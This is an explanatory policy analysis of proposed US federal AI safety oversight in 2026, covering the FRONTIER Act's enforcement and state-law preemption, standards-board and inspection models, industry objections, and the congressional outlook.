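An enforcer that is independent of companies may still depend on the president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He sees this as a reason not to make an agency responsible for enforcing AI safety.

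Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to stop a model, and could overrule the Under Secretary who runs the technical work. The Secretary would have to give reasons, hold a hearing if the company asked, and notify Congress within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to impose another sudden ban like the one in June, though an administration might claim a different national security reason.

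These rules protect companies from a government that acts too readily, but they do much less to prevent it from refusing to act. If a verifier warned the Secretary that a catastrophe was imminent, the Secretary could still choose not to act.

This danger is realistic, because an official whom the president can dismiss may hesitate to act against a company the president favours. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One remedy would be for a verifier's warning to trigger a short suspension automatically, unless the Secretary cancelled it and published the reasons.

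Gadinis would instead model AI oversight on accounting. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, they replaced it with a board separate from the profession, whose members worked full-time and gave up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. A similar board for AI could write rules, and auditors could check that developers followed them.

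The accounting model would keep technical standards out of White House control, but even a well-designed AI standards board would need government backing to stop a dangerous model. Companies follow accounting standards largely because laws and stock exchanges require them to. Private auditors approved Enron's accounts before it collapsed in 2001, and the next year Congress created a body to inspect auditors.

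### Overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from enforcing their own catastrophic-risk rules on developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' S.B. 315 as examples. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

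This is a reasonable aim, since a developer releases the same model in every state. The federal bill is also stricter than California's law in several ways. But it would stop states from tightening their rules if the federal ones proved too weak, and Congress has been much slower to act than California.

The bill could also leave developers with no enforceable framework, state or federal, for up to 12 months, because it gives them a year to publish their federal frameworks but does not delay the override. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

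States would keep some important powers. Their attorneys general could request federal incident reports and sue for federal penalties. States could also still use general laws that don't target AI developers, so California could probably have brought its current case against OpenAI.

Trahan's rewrite would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Jayapal's proposal would also let states pass stricter laws, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The administration has opposed many state rules and in January set up an AI task force at the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It has since moved that work to a broader task force, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

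### Models that cross borders

A US law can apply to foreign developers that want American customers. Hassabis's plan would eventually keep any model that failed its review off the US market, just as countries can refuse to admit an unsafe foreign airliner. This works for a model that people use through a company's servers, but much less well for one that anyone can download.

Aviation regulators have agreed to accept many of each other's findings so that they don't repeat the same work. AI companies would benefit from a similar arrangement, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that allies in Europe or Asia would readily accept an American body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. The United States and China had not signed the Paris call for common standards.

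Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France and the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, as moving apart despite these meetings.

Nuclear weapons control is one precedent for inspection between rivals. International inspectors have agreements with more than 180 states to check the uranium and plutonium they declare. AI inspectors could count advanced chips and visit large data centres, which are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to establish what someone had trained on those chips, especially without learning secrets the country wanted to protect.

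### The case against these proposals

One fear is that large companies would control their regulator. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). They may want predictable rules after the confusion in June, but they may also expect to help write them.

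Smaller developers already have grounds for complaint, because they can't prepare for rules that only their larger competitors have seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies in August to discuss a voluntary review system, but kept the details private.

Publishing the rules would solve much of this. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If a review took 50 specialists costing $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million a year, less than 1% of such a company's yearly AI spending. This objection applies much more strongly to Jayapal's charters, which would cover companies of every size.

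Critics also worry that outside enforcement would delay releases. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a company to wait for approval, so it should slow releases only when the government suspends a model or a company stops to fix a problem. By contrast, a compulsory review of up to 30 days could delay every covered release.

The most influential objection in Washington is that rules would help China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models.

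American restrictions can't explain much of Kimi K3's quality, because it came out only five weeks after the government suspended Anthropic's models, and developers take months to train a model. China also requires developers to file safety assessments before they offer a public chatbot. The objection about Chinese competition is stronger against long reviews. If an American rule delayed every new model for a year, Chinese companies could catch up, and the rule might not cover their downloadable models. The objection is weak against audits and incident reports, because they don't delay releases.

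### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

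Democrats have not decided who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. States may act sooner, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

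On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that did not report incidents.

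The Force has 120 days, until the first half of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It seems unlikely to recommend a strong regulator. One of its aims is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its vice chair, Emil Michael, said on 4 November that it would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. He warned that without a clear framework, Congress could write a regulation that would "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.
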